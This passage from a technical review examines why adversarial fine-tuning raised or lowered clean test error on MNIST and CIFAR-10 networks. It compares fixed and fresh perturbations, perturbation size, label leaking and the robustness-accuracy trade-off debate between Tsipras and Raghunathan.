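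Perturbation size also seems an incomplete explanation for the fully connected network's result. The network made 320 more mistakes after fine-tuning, but its ε was about 0.10 by the estimate above, close to the 0.08 at which Nøkland got 0.78% error from networks trained without any clean digits. The explanation fits LeNet better, since its perturbations were about two and a half times as large. However, perturbations nearly as large as LeNet's did not harm the maxout networks of 2014.

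A more direct test would have been to fine-tune on fast-gradient-sign examples with a smaller ε and measure the clean error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the fast-gradient-sign experiment on NIN with a learning rate 90% lower, but they did so to show that judging a network's robustness by the fast gradient sign method can mislead. The method exaggerated the benefit of the fine-tuning and missed a loss of robustness after the first epoch, which DeepFool detected. The paper gives no clean test error for this run, so it does not show whether gentler fine-tuning would have avoided the damage.

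In a footnote, they acknowledged that Goodfellow and colleagues had reported an improvement in 2014, which seemed to conflict with their own result. They called the earlier set-up "significantly different" because it used a modified cost function, whereas they had done "straightforward fine-tuning". They did not try the modified cost function.

Their experiment is therefore evidence against using fast-gradient-sign examples in this way, not against adversarial training as a regulariser. They concluded that fine-tuning on examples closer to the decision boundary could improve a classifier's performance.

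### Repetitions with small perturbations

Two other groups fine-tuned networks on small adversarial perturbations and reported test errors on clean data. Yan and colleagues repeated the DeepFool procedure, with a fixed set of examples, as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned for five epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, used a different attack. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, so they could find the nearest adversarial example in such a region by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. They measured distance by the L∞ norm. They also required the network to be confident in its wrong answer, because otherwise rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels often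 undid the attack. Unlike Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, they fine-tuned on the clean images as well as the adversarial ones. In some runs they then attacked the fine-tuned network and trained it for a second round. For comparison, they fine-tuned on examples from the L-BFGS search.

| Source | Network and attack | Error before | Error after | Fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | LeNet (MNIST), DeepFool | 0.98% | 0.82% | 16 |
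| Yan and colleagues | Fully connected (MNIST), DeepFool | 1.69% | 1.51% | 18 |
| Yan and colleagues | Small convolutional (CIFAR-10), DeepFool | 20.26% | 19.35% | 91 |
| Yan and colleagues | NIN (CIFAR-10), DeepFool | 10.36% | 10.13% | 23 |
| Bastani and colleagues | LeNet (MNIST), L-BFGS, two rounds | 0.92% | 0.85% | 7 |
| Bastani and colleagues | LeNet (MNIST), linear programming, two rounds | 0.92% | 0.77% | 15 |
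| Bastani and colleagues | NIN (CIFAR-10), linear programming, one round | 8.69% | 9.65% | −96 |

Without pairing, none of the gains exceeds 1.6 standard errors. On MNIST they all go in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging, but they are not independent, because they all use the same test digits and Yan's LeNet is the one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already improved in the same way. The baselines are the networks before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the extra epochs. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned on clean digits, but published the result only as a curve.

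The results on NIN conflict. Bastani and colleagues' network made 96 more mistakes after fine-tuning, a difference of 2.3 standard errors, though they described its accuracy as similar to the original. The earlier version of the DeepFool paper reported a drop in accuracy of about the same size, but Yan and colleagues found a small gain.

Bastani and colleagues did not fine-tune on fast-gradient-sign examples, because the method hardly ever fooled their LeNet. It succeeded on one test digit in 10,000 with a change of 20 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.08, while linear programming found adversarial examples within the same limit for 7% of them. If other LeNets resist a single step this well, that would explain why a rule that requires 90% misclassification leads to a large ε.

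Yan and colleagues' own method, Deep Defense, uses the size of DeepFool's perturbation r as part of the loss. For every correctly classified training image, it adds a penalty proportional to

exp(−c·‖r‖₂ / ‖x‖₂)

They set c to 25 on MNIST. An image whose perturbation is 5% of its norm then receives a penalty about 40 times as large as one whose perturbation is 20%, so training concentrates on images close to the boundary. The penalty is reversed for misclassified images, drawing them towards the boundary. Training keeps the ordinary loss on clean images. It also recomputes r as the network changes and accounts for how each change in the weights would alter r, which neither the fixed DeepFool set nor the 2014 objective does.

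This reduced the clean error to 0.66% for LeNet and 1.35% for the fully connected network, which are 32 and 34 fewer mistakes, respectively, than before fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues used the same fine-tuning schedule for the fixed DeepFool set, so extra training cannot explain the difference between the two methods. That difference is 16 images for each network, or about one standard error.

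## Which differences in training set-up could explain the disagreement

The experiments that lowered the error on clean MNIST digits differed in many ways from the 2015 fine-tuning experiment that raised it to 4.4%. The original papers used different networks, so comparing them can only suggest a cause. A few later experiments changed only one or two things at a time, and their results make some explanations less likely.

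### One formula for the three procedures

The mixed objective, perturbed-only training and plain fine-tuning all minimise the average, over the training digits, of

α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x + δ, y)

Here α is the weight on the clean digit and δ is the perturbation. With the fast gradient sign method, δ can be fresh or fixed:

- Fresh: δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), which changes whenever training changes θ.
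- Fixed: δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ₀, x, y)), where θ₀ stands for the network's weights before fine-tuning.

Goodfellow and colleagues used fresh perturbations with α = 0.5, and Nøkland used fresh ones with α = 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used fixed ones with α = 0. Most of the other settings differed too:

| | Mixed objective, 2014 | Perturbed-only, 2015 | Plain fine-tuning, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
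| Starting weights | Random | Random | Already trained |
| Length of training | Set by the stopping rule | 150 epochs | 5 extra epochs at half the learning rate |
| Stopping rule | Validation error (adversarial for the wide network) | None | None |
| Perturbation size ε | 0.25 | 0.08 | About 0.26 (LeNet) and 0.11 (fully connected) |
| Network | Two maxout layers of 240 or 1,600 units | Two layers of 400 to 1,200 units | LeNet, or fully connected layers of 500 and 150 units |
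| Dropout | Yes | No | None mentioned |

Nøkland reported low error without dropout or early stopping, so neither can be essential. LeNet does not seem to be the problem either, because Huang and colleagues reported lower error on it with fresh perturbations, although they kept dropout.

### The clean loss term

Leaving clean digits out of the loss does not by itself raise the clean error, since Nøkland's networks never trained on them. Huang and colleagues tried the loss with and without the clean term, using fresh perturbations in both cases. On LeNet, the two versions differed by only three test images. On CIFAR-10, the version without the clean term made 80 fewer mistakes, or 40 fewer with batch normalisation. These comparisons may not isolate α, because they used L2 perturbations for the version without the clean term and did not state the norm for the other.

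Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, varied the share of clean images directly. They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In each batch of 32 images they replaced k with freshly perturbed versions. They gave each perturbed image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so α = (32 − k)/(32 − 0.7k), assuming that they kept this weight in every run:

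| Perturbed images per batch, k | α | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21.8% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 21.7% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 21.9% |
| 16 | 0.77 | 22.4% |
| 24 | 0.53 | 22.9% |
| 32 | 0 | 23.7% |

Removing the clean images altogether added 1.9 points of error, about seven standard errors even without pairing, so the clean term can matter. But mistakes rose by only 9%, whereas plain fine-tuning more than quadrupled LeNet's mistakes on MNIST. The missing clean term may have contributed to that increase, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

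### Starting weights and length of training

Starting from a trained network is not always harmful, since fine-tuning on DeepFool examples left clean error about the same or slightly lower. Kurakin and colleagues also tested a late start on ImageNet, training on clean images alone for the first 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 updates before adding perturbed ones. Once training passed 70,000 updates, clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of what it was without the delay.

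Short training is a more plausible explanation. The fine-tuned networks were trained on each perturbed digit five times, whereas Nøkland's were trained on each digit 150 times, and those with logistic or rectified linear units needed about 50 epochs to converge. A network that suddenly has to classify heavily perturbed digits may get worse at clean ones before it learns to handle both.

Yan and colleagues saw something similar on ImageNet. They fine-tuned networks either with fixed DeepFool examples or with the 2014 objective. In both cases clean accuracy dropped when fine-tuning began and was still unsatisfactory after ten epochs. They suspected that the networks needed more epochs and a better mixture of clean and perturbed images, and noted that Kurakin and colleagues had trained for roughly 187 epochs. Fresh perturbations and a clean loss term therefore do not always prevent an early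 drop in clean accuracy.

On MNIST, however, five epochs of fine-tuning on DeepFool examples did no damage. Short training could therefore explain the damage only with the larger perturbations.

### Perturbation size

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured their perturbations by the L∞ norm. As a fraction of the brightest pixel, the fast-gradient-sign perturbations averaged 0.26 for LeNet and 0.11 for the fully connected network, close to the estimates from the L2 norms. DeepFool perturbations, computed to minimise the L∞ norm, averaged only 0.10 and 0.04.

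Perturbations about as large as those used with LeNet did no harm in 2014, even though the attack fooled an ordinary network on about 90% of images. Perturbation size alone therefore does not seem to explain the damage.

The fully connected network's ε was also close to Nøkland's 0.08. The network had about 469,000 weights, and Nøkland's smallest had about 478,000. Yet the fully connected network had 4.9% error after fine-tuning, while Nøkland's smallest network reached 0.83% with rectified linear units. The other obvious differences are that the fully connected network started from trained weights and trained for only five epochs on a fixed set of perturbed digits.

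Large perturbations could also do harm by making labels wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that magnified perturbations can change a digit's true class, and showed a 1 turning into a 7 as they enlarged a DeepFool perturbation. Training the network to call that image a 1 would teach it something false. Such mislabelling is less likely to have happened with the fast gradient sign method, whose changes look like dense noise over the whole image and leave digits legible at ε = 0.25.

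### Fine-tuning with smaller steps

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, fine-tuned LeNet on a fixed set of fast-gradient-sign digits but got the opposite result from Moosavi-Dezfooli's group. For each digit, they searched along the attack direction for the smallest step that changed the network's prediction, rather than using one ε for all images.

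They trained three LeNets from different random seeds and fine-tuned each three times, with the perturbed digits in a different order each time. Average clean error fell from 0.937% to 0.790% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with a fixed set of fast-gradient-sign examples therefore doesn't have to raise a trained LeNet's clean error, at least when the steps are small.

The improvement itself is less certain. The standard deviation between networks was 0.110 points before fine-tuning and 0.122 points after. The nine fine-tuned networks came from only three starting networks, so the gain of about 15 images is roughly 1.5 to 1.9 standard errors, counting only variation between networks. Fine-tuning also lasted 20,000 updates, twice as long as the original training. Rozsa and colleagues did not report a control trained on clean digits for those extra updates, so longer training could account for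 some or all of the gain.

They tried other sets of images too:

| Training images | Clean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original digits only | 0.937% | 0.110 points |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.790% | 0.122 points |
| Raw gradient instead of its sign | 0.697% | 0.031 points |
| Steps towards each of the nine wrong classes | 0.683% | 0.057 points |
| The same steps, made 5% longer | 0.673% | 0.035 points |
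| A million slightly deformed digits, no attack | 0.697% | 0.021 points |

The deformed digits came from InfiMNIST, a program that makes new digits through small geometric changes and added noise. Networks trained on them for 30,000 updates, the same total as the other networks, did as well as those fine-tuned on raw-gradient examples. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples needed far fewer images (37,663 for the raw gradient), but their effect on clean error was not unusual for extra training images.

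Rozsa and colleagues also varied the size of the perturbations indirectly. They scored each perturbed digit by its similarity to the original, after correcting for shifts and rotations, and trained separate networks on digits with different scores. Digits with intermediate scores worked better than those with the highest or lowest. This agrees with Moosavi-Dezfooli's view that perturbations can be too large, but suggests that they can also be too small.

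They thought fresh examples probably had an advantage, because the 2014 objective had reached an error of 0.782%, slightly below their 0.790%. The difference is less than one test image, and it is between a wide maxout network and LeNet, so it is no evidence about whether fresh examples help.

### How a fixed set can mislead a network

A small, freshly computed perturbation adds about ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient to the loss. This penalty cannot be negative, so training can reduce it only by flattening the loss around the digit.

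A fixed δ adds about δ·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) to the loss. This term has the same value at the start, but training can then make it negative. This happens if the loss falls in the direction of δ, so that adding the perturbation makes the network more confident in the correct answer. The network has then learned to predict the label partly from the perturbation, which is absent from clean digits.

In logistic regression, the perturbation alone is enough to identify the label, because the attack adds −ε·sign(w) to every image of one class and +ε·sign(w) to every image of the other. A deep network's perturbations vary from image to image, but they still depend partly on the correct label.

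The three-pixel model used earlier, with weights 2, −3 and 1, shows how this could damage clean accuracy. Suppose clean images of class A score 1.2, clean images of class B score −1.2, and the model chooses A whenever the score is positive. An attack with ε = 0.25 moves each score by 1.5, so perturbed images of class A score −0.3 and those of class B 0.3. Suppose also that training can adjust only one number, a, which multiplies the score and starts at 1.

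With a fixed set and no clean images, training makes a negative. This reverses the model's decisions, so it gets every perturbed image right and every clean image wrong. Other set-ups behave differently:

| Training images | What happens to a | Decisions on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ε = 0.25, α = 0 | Falls below zero | All wrong |
| Fixed, ε = 0.25, α = 0.5 | Rises to about 1.4 | All right |
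| Fresh, ε = 0.25, α = 0 | Falls towards zero | Right, but with little confidence |
| Fixed, ε = 0.1, α = 0 | Rises | All right |
| Fixed DeepFool examples, α = 0 | Starts to fall, about 14 times more slowly | Right at first, wrong if training continues for long enough |

Fresh perturbations prevent the reversal because the attack changes with the model. If a became negative, the attack would push class A images up to a score of 2.7, and the reversed model would confidently misclassify them. At ε = 0.1 the attack does not push any image across the boundary, so reversing the decisions would gain nothing. DeepFool pushes images only just across it (to −0.024 for class A), so they have little influence on a.

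In this model, the effect of a perturbation depends on its size relative to the distance from the boundary. That could explain why ε of about 0.11 harmed the fully connected network as much as 0.26 harmed LeNet, since each was large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Real networks have many features besides the attacked one, and 4.4% error is far from a complete reversal, so any reversal in the 2015 experiment was only slight.

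Nøkland gave a related reason why fresh perturbations help. Each one points roughly towards the nearest decision boundary, and training pushes that boundary away. The next time the digit is used, a different boundary may be nearest, so the margin gradually grows in each direction where it was small. A fixed perturbation keeps pointing in its original direction even when another boundary has become the nearest.

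*Learning to Confuse* (2019) shows how much perturbing the training set can lower a network's accuracy. Its perturbations came from a second network trained to make them as harmful as possible, not from the fast gradient sign method. A classifier trained on the perturbed MNIST digits got only 0.25% of clean test digits right, compared with 99.32% after ordinary training. Random guessing would get about 10%, so the classifier must have learned something systematically wrong.

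*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) directly compares fixed and fresh perturbations, though not on MNIST. One logistic regression model trained on clean data plus ten perturbed copies, which PGD had generated once from an ordinary model. Another trained on PGD examples generated afresh. On unperturbed data, the fixed version had a lower balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) than the fresh one, 69.6% against 74.0%, even though its training set included clean data. The 4.4-point difference is large compared with the 0.19-point spread reported for the fresh version, but the paper gives no spread for the fixed one.

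### Label leaking

Networks can learn to read labels from fresh perturbations too, which Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image perturbed by an attack that used the correct label, but misclassifies the same image when it is perturbed by an attack that did not.

They trained one Inception network with the fast gradient sign method. They trained another with a one-step attack that moves each image towards the class that the network considers least likely, which does not require the correct label. They then tested each network against the attack it had trained on, with ε given in brightness levels out of 255:

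| Attack | Error on clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 23.4% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| Towards the least likely class | 22.7% | 27.2% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 28.0% |

The first network did far better on attacked images than on clean ones, which should be impossible if the attack only makes images harder to classify. Kurakin and colleagues thought that a single-step attack that uses the correct label changes images in such a simple and predictable way that the network learns to recognise the change. The effect vanished when they used attacks that took many steps or did not use the correct label.

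The fast gradient sign method, which leaked the correct label most, also reduced clean accuracy most. In a comparison after 90,000 updates, training with it raised clean error from 23.2% to 25.1%. Four one-step attacks that do not use the correct label raised it by only 0.4 or 0.5 points. Of the two other attacks that do use the label, one raised clean error by 1.2 points and the other, with far smaller perturbations, did not change it. These results are consistent with a network becoming worse at classifying clean images when it relies on the perturbation, though these are single runs and the attacks differed in other ways.

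Training on the mixed objective with fresh perturbations caused little label leaking on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network of 2014 and found that it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, at ε = 0.3. Its error was still higher on adversarial digits than on clean ones at every perturbation size they listed from 0.05 to 0.5. A fixed set of perturbations should be easier to learn, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not test their fine-tuned networks for leaking.

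*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes that leaking requires the correct label. It reports leaking even when the attack did not use that label, and attributes the effect to one-step adversarial training in general. After such training, a step in the attack direction can lower the loss instead of raising it. Leaking may occur without the correct label because an accurate network's prediction usually matches it, so an attack based on the prediction reveals nearly as much as one based on the label.

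Overfitting to one attack's examples does not always harm clean accuracy. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned LeNet on clean digits and adversarial examples from the L-BFGS search. The share of test digits for which that search found an adversarial example within 20 brightness levels fell from 1.32% to 0.99%. With their own linear-programming attack, the share fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%. They concluded that the network had overfitted to the L-BFGS examples, but its clean error did not rise, perhaps because the training set still included the clean digits and the perturbations were small.

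### Combinations of differences

The explanation that fits best is a combination of large perturbations, a fixed set and no clean loss term. Fine-tuning on fast-gradient-sign digits in 2015 had all three, and clean error rose sharply. The other MNIST experiments lacked at least one of them:

| Experiment | Large perturbations | Fixed set | No clean term | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed objective, 2014 | Yes | No | No | Lower |
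| Nøkland's perturbed-only training | Moderate | No | Yes | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples | No | Yes | Yes | Slightly lower |
| Rozsa's small fast-gradient-sign steps | No | Yes | Apparently | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on fast-gradient-sign examples, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much higher |

Large perturbations followed by too little training would explain the results in the table just as well. The 2014 networks trained for much longer, and the other fine-tuning experiments used smaller perturbations.

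No published experiment seems to vary α, freshness and ε separately on one MNIST network. Huang's group came closest to isolating α. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned MNIST networks with the 2014 objective at several values of ε, but they reported the clean accuracies only in a graph and did not compare the results with training on a fixed set of fast-gradient-sign examples.

### A fair comparison

The cause of the damage should be easy to test, because 340 extra mistakes are visible in a single run. One could repeat the harmful fine-tuning on the same LeNet, changing one thing at a time: add a clean loss term, recompute the perturbations at every update, halve ε, or train for 150 epochs instead of five. If the network was fitting fixed perturbations, fresh ones should prevent most of the damage, and longer training on the fixed set should not repair it. If the training was too short, more epochs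 should bring the clean error back down.

It would also help to record three error rates after each epoch: on clean test digits, on test digits perturbed using the original network, and on test digits perturbed using the current one. A network that had learned to rely on the fixed perturbations would do well on digits perturbed using the original network while getting worse on clean digits.

Showing that adversarial training lowers clean error is harder, because the claimed gains are small. Such an experiment needs several controls:

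- Ordinary training from random weights, for as many updates as the adversarial version.
- Extra training on clean digits for every fine-tuned network, with the same starting weights and learning rate.
- Random noise of a separately tuned size, since the useful sizes for noise and attacks differ.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training for the same number of updates. Nøkland found that generating fresh perturbations added roughly 70% to the time per epoch, so it would be fair to try an ordinary run that is 70% longer as well. Every method, including ordinary training, should get the same number of trial settings, scored on validation digits. Otherwise the method with more settings to adjust has more chances of a lucky result.

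The number of seeds needed depends on how much networks vary between seeds. Suppose the true gain is ten test images, as in the drop in error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and the choice of test digits adds a standard error of a little over two images. An experiment would then need about ten seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level if the standard deviation between seeds is six images, as in Miyato's ordinary networks. It would need about 40 if the standard deviation is 12 images, close to what Rozsa and colleagues saw.

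A paired test can use all of these runs. For each test digit, one would calculate the share of seeds that misread it under each method and subtract one share from the other. The average of these differences is the difference in clean error. Resampling both the digits and the seeds gives a standard error that accounts for chance in both. For fine-tuning, resampling should keep networks that share starting weights together. Adding the 50,000 test digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered would cut the noise from the choice of digits by a factor of about 2.4.

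## Stronger attacks and the dispute over accuracy loss on MNIST, 2017 to 2026

Goodfellow's and Miyato's groups trained on adversarial examples largely in the hope of lowering clean error. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues instead aimed to train a network that no permitted change to an image could fool. They judged their networks mainly by robust accuracy and accepted any loss of clean accuracy in exchange. Over the next two years, researchers disagreed about whether MNIST networks must lose clean accuracy to become robust.

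### Min-max training

Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed digits, minimising the worst-case loss over all permitted changes δ:

min over θ of the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If the largest loss within the limit is small for an image, no attack within that limit can fool the network on that image. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and searched for the largest loss with PGD, starting from a random point within the limit and taking 40 steps of 0.01.

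Each weight update treats the perturbation δ as fixed, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done in 2014. Danskin's theorem justifies this if PGD has found the worst δ. The gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the gradient of the loss at that δ, so the update can ignore how δ would change with the weights. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss did fall steadily during training.

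The network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and then a layer of 1,024 units. Its accuracy on the test digits was as follows:

| Test digits | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 6.4% | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | Not given | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, best of 20 starts | Not given | 89.3% |

PGD training made the network far more robust, but clean error rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. That is about 40 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images (between 30 and 50, given the rounding), or 2.8 standard errors, treating the two sets of errors as independent. Mądry and colleagues reported no repeated runs and did not discuss the drop in accuracy.

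They also trained networks on fresh fast-gradient-sign examples, apparently without clean images. With large perturbations, the networks overfitted to the attack through label leaking, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. With small perturbations the overfitting disappeared, because the loss is then close to linear and one step finds nearly the same examples as PGD. The fine-tuning experiment of 2015 combined large perturbations with a fixed set of examples and no clean loss term. The fixed set may have increased the harm, but does not seem to be necessary for it, since fresh examples also did harm.

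Network size also mattered. Mądry and colleagues began with a convolutional network that had two filters in one layer and four in the next, and repeatedly doubled its size. Ordinary training could make even a small network accurate, but small networks trained with PGD gave every digit the same label.

In the larger network, Mądry and colleagues found a simple defence. Only three of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and each had a single nonzero weight, so the layer mostly compared each pixel's brightness with a threshold. If every MNIST pixel were exactly 0 or 1, a threshold at 0.5 would undo any change smaller than 0.5 and lose no information. Real digits have grey edges, so thresholds lose a little, but few image collections can be thresholded with so little loss. Thresholding did not fully explain the network's robustness, however. When they built these features into a network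 by hand and trained it in the ordinary way, PGD fooled it on every test digit.

### Small and large training sets

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, kept the network architecture fixed and varied the number of training images. With few MNIST digits, PGD training improved clean accuracy. The benefit shrank as they added digits, and eventually PGD training did worse than ordinary training. They plotted these results as curves and also gave exact figures for the full training set.

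In a further experiment, they made half of each training batch clean, to check that the loss of accuracy did not come merely from leaving clean images out. Converted into mistakes on the 10,000 clean test digits, their results are:

| Attack used in training | ε | Perturbed images only | Half clean, half perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0 | 69 | 69 |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 64 | 57 |
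| L∞ | 0.2 | 101 | 78 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 263 | 83 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 59 | 65 |
| L2 | 1.5 | 76 | 71 |
| L2 | 2.5 | 221 | 88 |

Training only on perturbed images at an L∞ limit of 0.3 added 194 mistakes, or nearly 11 standard errors. At the smallest perturbation size for each norm, the networks made 4 to 12 fewer mistakes than the ordinary network. These gains are at most 1.1 standard errors, so they are weak evidence of a benefit, but they do not fit the steady decline in accuracy as ε grows that Tsipras and colleagues described.

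They concluded that the loss persisted when they mixed in clean images. On MNIST, their own figures support this only weakly. At ε = 0.3, mixing reduced the number of extra mistakes from 194 to 14, or 1.1 standard errors. The largest loss that remained was 19 mistakes, for L2 perturbations of 2.5, and that is only 1.5 standard errors. Every row also shares the same baseline of 69 mistakes, so a lucky baseline would make all the other networks look worse. (On CIFAR-10, by contrast, substantial losses remained.)

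Tsipras and colleagues added that mixing usually lowered robust accuracy roughly in proportion to the clean accuracy it gained. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, however, mixing raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 89.9% to 89.5%. A network of this design can therefore be almost as robust with far fewer than 194 extra mistakes.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

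For some kinds of data, a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable, however many examples there are. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an artificial problem with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of input feature:

- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

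Suppose p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/30, so it has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses this average gets 99.87% of examples right, compared with 95% for one that uses x₁ alone.

An attacker who can change each feature by 2η = 0.2 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y. The averaging classifier is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The same attack can only move x₁ from 1 to 0.8 or from −1 to −0.8, which leaves its sign unchanged.

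No other classifier escapes the trade-off. Let u be a classifier's error rate on clean examples whose strong feature agrees with the label, and v its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature disagrees. Its overall clean error is

e = p·u + (1 − p)·v

Now suppose the attacker shifts the weak features and leaves x₁ alone. Take an example of class +1 with x₁ = +1. After the attack, its weak features look exactly like those of class −1. The classifier cannot tell it apart from a clean example of class −1 whose strong feature disagrees with the label. It gives the right answer, +1, exactly as often as it gets such clean examples wrong. Averaged over the two classes, that happens with probability v. By the same reasoning, it is right on attacked examples whose strong feature disagrees with probability u. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

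p·v + (1 − p)·u

Robust accuracy depends mostly on v being large, while a low clean error limits how large v can be. For a given e, the attacked accuracy is highest if all the clean errors fall on examples whose strong feature disagrees, so that u = 0 and v = e/(1 − p). Robust accuracy is therefore at most

p·e/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that training a linear classifier against the attack produces this classifier, because the training gives the weak features zero weight.

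MNIST does not much resemble this example. The network trained on half-clean batches at ε = 0.3 had 99.17% clean accuracy, so with p = 0.95 its robust accuracy could not exceed 16%, yet it was 89.5%. For the formula to allow that, p would have to be at least 0.991. A classifier that used only the strong feature would then make at most 92 mistakes on 10,000 examples, about 20 more than the ordinary MNIST network. A trade-off of this kind could therefore explain a small loss of clean accuracy, but not 194 extra mistakes. (This calculation assumes that PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples. If a stronger attack found more, p could be somewhat lower.)

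The distinction between strong and weak features may better explain why adversarial training helps when there are few training images. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell MNIST 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. They pointed out that some weak correlations in a limited training set arise by chance. Among N images, a pixel unrelated to the label will typically show a correlation of about 1/√N, which is 0.09 for 120 images and 0.004 for 60,000. Ignoring weakly correlated pixels would therefore remove a good deal of noise from a small training set, but more useful information than noise from a large one.

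### A reply about unfinished training

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, got a different result on the full MNIST training set. They trained a small three-layer convolutional network on all 60,000 digits and on ten smaller sets, the smallest with 120. They used the same attack as Mądry and colleagues, with 40 steps of 0.01 and ε = 0.3. For each set size, they trained for 200 epochs and averaged two runs.

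Adversarial training gave lower clean test error than ordinary training. The advantage was largest with few training digits and shrank as the training set grew, until both methods reached the same small error. The network adversarially trained on all 60,000 digits also had 91% robust accuracy, so it resisted the attack while keeping its clean accuracy.

Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the earlier loss to training that had not converged, even after many epochs. They used Xavier initialisation, which draws each layer's starting weights at random, with a variance based on the number of connections into and out of the layer, to keep signals at a similar scale throughout the network. They found that starting weights greatly affected adversarial training but not ordinary training. With Xavier initialisation, adversarial training converged faster and the loss of clean accuracy disappeared.

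Two other results make this explanation plausible. Networks trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 misclassified about 120 clean images in the 2017 experiment and 263 in the 2018 one. Both networks had the same design, so something about the second one's training must have lowered its accuracy. And when Tsipras and colleagues added clean images to the batches, most of the accuracy loss disappeared with little loss of robustness, as one would expect if training on perturbed images alone had stopped short of a good solution.

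A direct test would train the same network from both kinds of starting weights and compare its error on the training digits, since a network that has not converged should still misclassify many of them. Raghunathan and colleagues reported that their networks correctly classified every clean training digit and more than 99% of the attacked ones, but they published no such figures for other starting weights. Tsipras and colleagues gave no training accuracy for their convolutional networks.

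The reply's experiment is also too small to show that adversarial training improves clean accuracy on the full dataset. If networks vary by six test images between seeds, as Miyato's ordinary networks did, the difference between two averages of two runs has a standard error of six images, before counting the choice of test digits. Two methods that seem to reach the same error could therefore easily differ by ten images, the size of the gain from 0.94% to 0.84% in 2014. A loss of 194 images would have been obvious, though, and a loss of 40 probably would have been too. Raghunathan and colleagues published the differences only as a chart, so a more exact calculation isn't possible.

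Two runs are even weaker evidence for the smallest training sets, where results depend heavily on which digits are in the set. In Miyato's experiments with 100 labels, results for the networks trained with random perturbations had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. But the two groups agree that adversarial training helps when MNIST digits are scarce, and their agreement is stronger evidence than either chart alone.

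### The staircase

The two groups also disagree about what kind of problem could cause a loss of accuracy. In the example with strong and weak features, no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues considered the opposite case, in which the correct answer is the same for every permitted version of an input. The best possible predictor then has the same loss with or without an attack. Any other predictor's worst-case loss is at least as high as its ordinary loss, which is at least as high as the best predictor's. With unlimited data, ordinary and adversarial training should therefore lead to the same predictor, provided the model can represent it.

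That condition seems reasonable for MNIST, since people can still read digits after changes of this size. But Raghunathan and colleagues used a simple regression problem to show that adversarial training can either hurt or help when the training set is finite. Most inputs in the problem are whole numbers k, and a few lie slightly to one side, at k − ε or k + ε. The target for all three is m·k plus random noise, where m is the slope. The attack may replace any of the three inputs with another.

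They fitted smooth curves, made of cubic pieces, with a penalty on curvature. The effect of the attack is easiest to see for a straight line of slope b. If the line misses a target at a whole number by r, its worst-case squared error there is

(|r| + ε|b|)² = r² + 2ε|b||r| + ε²b²

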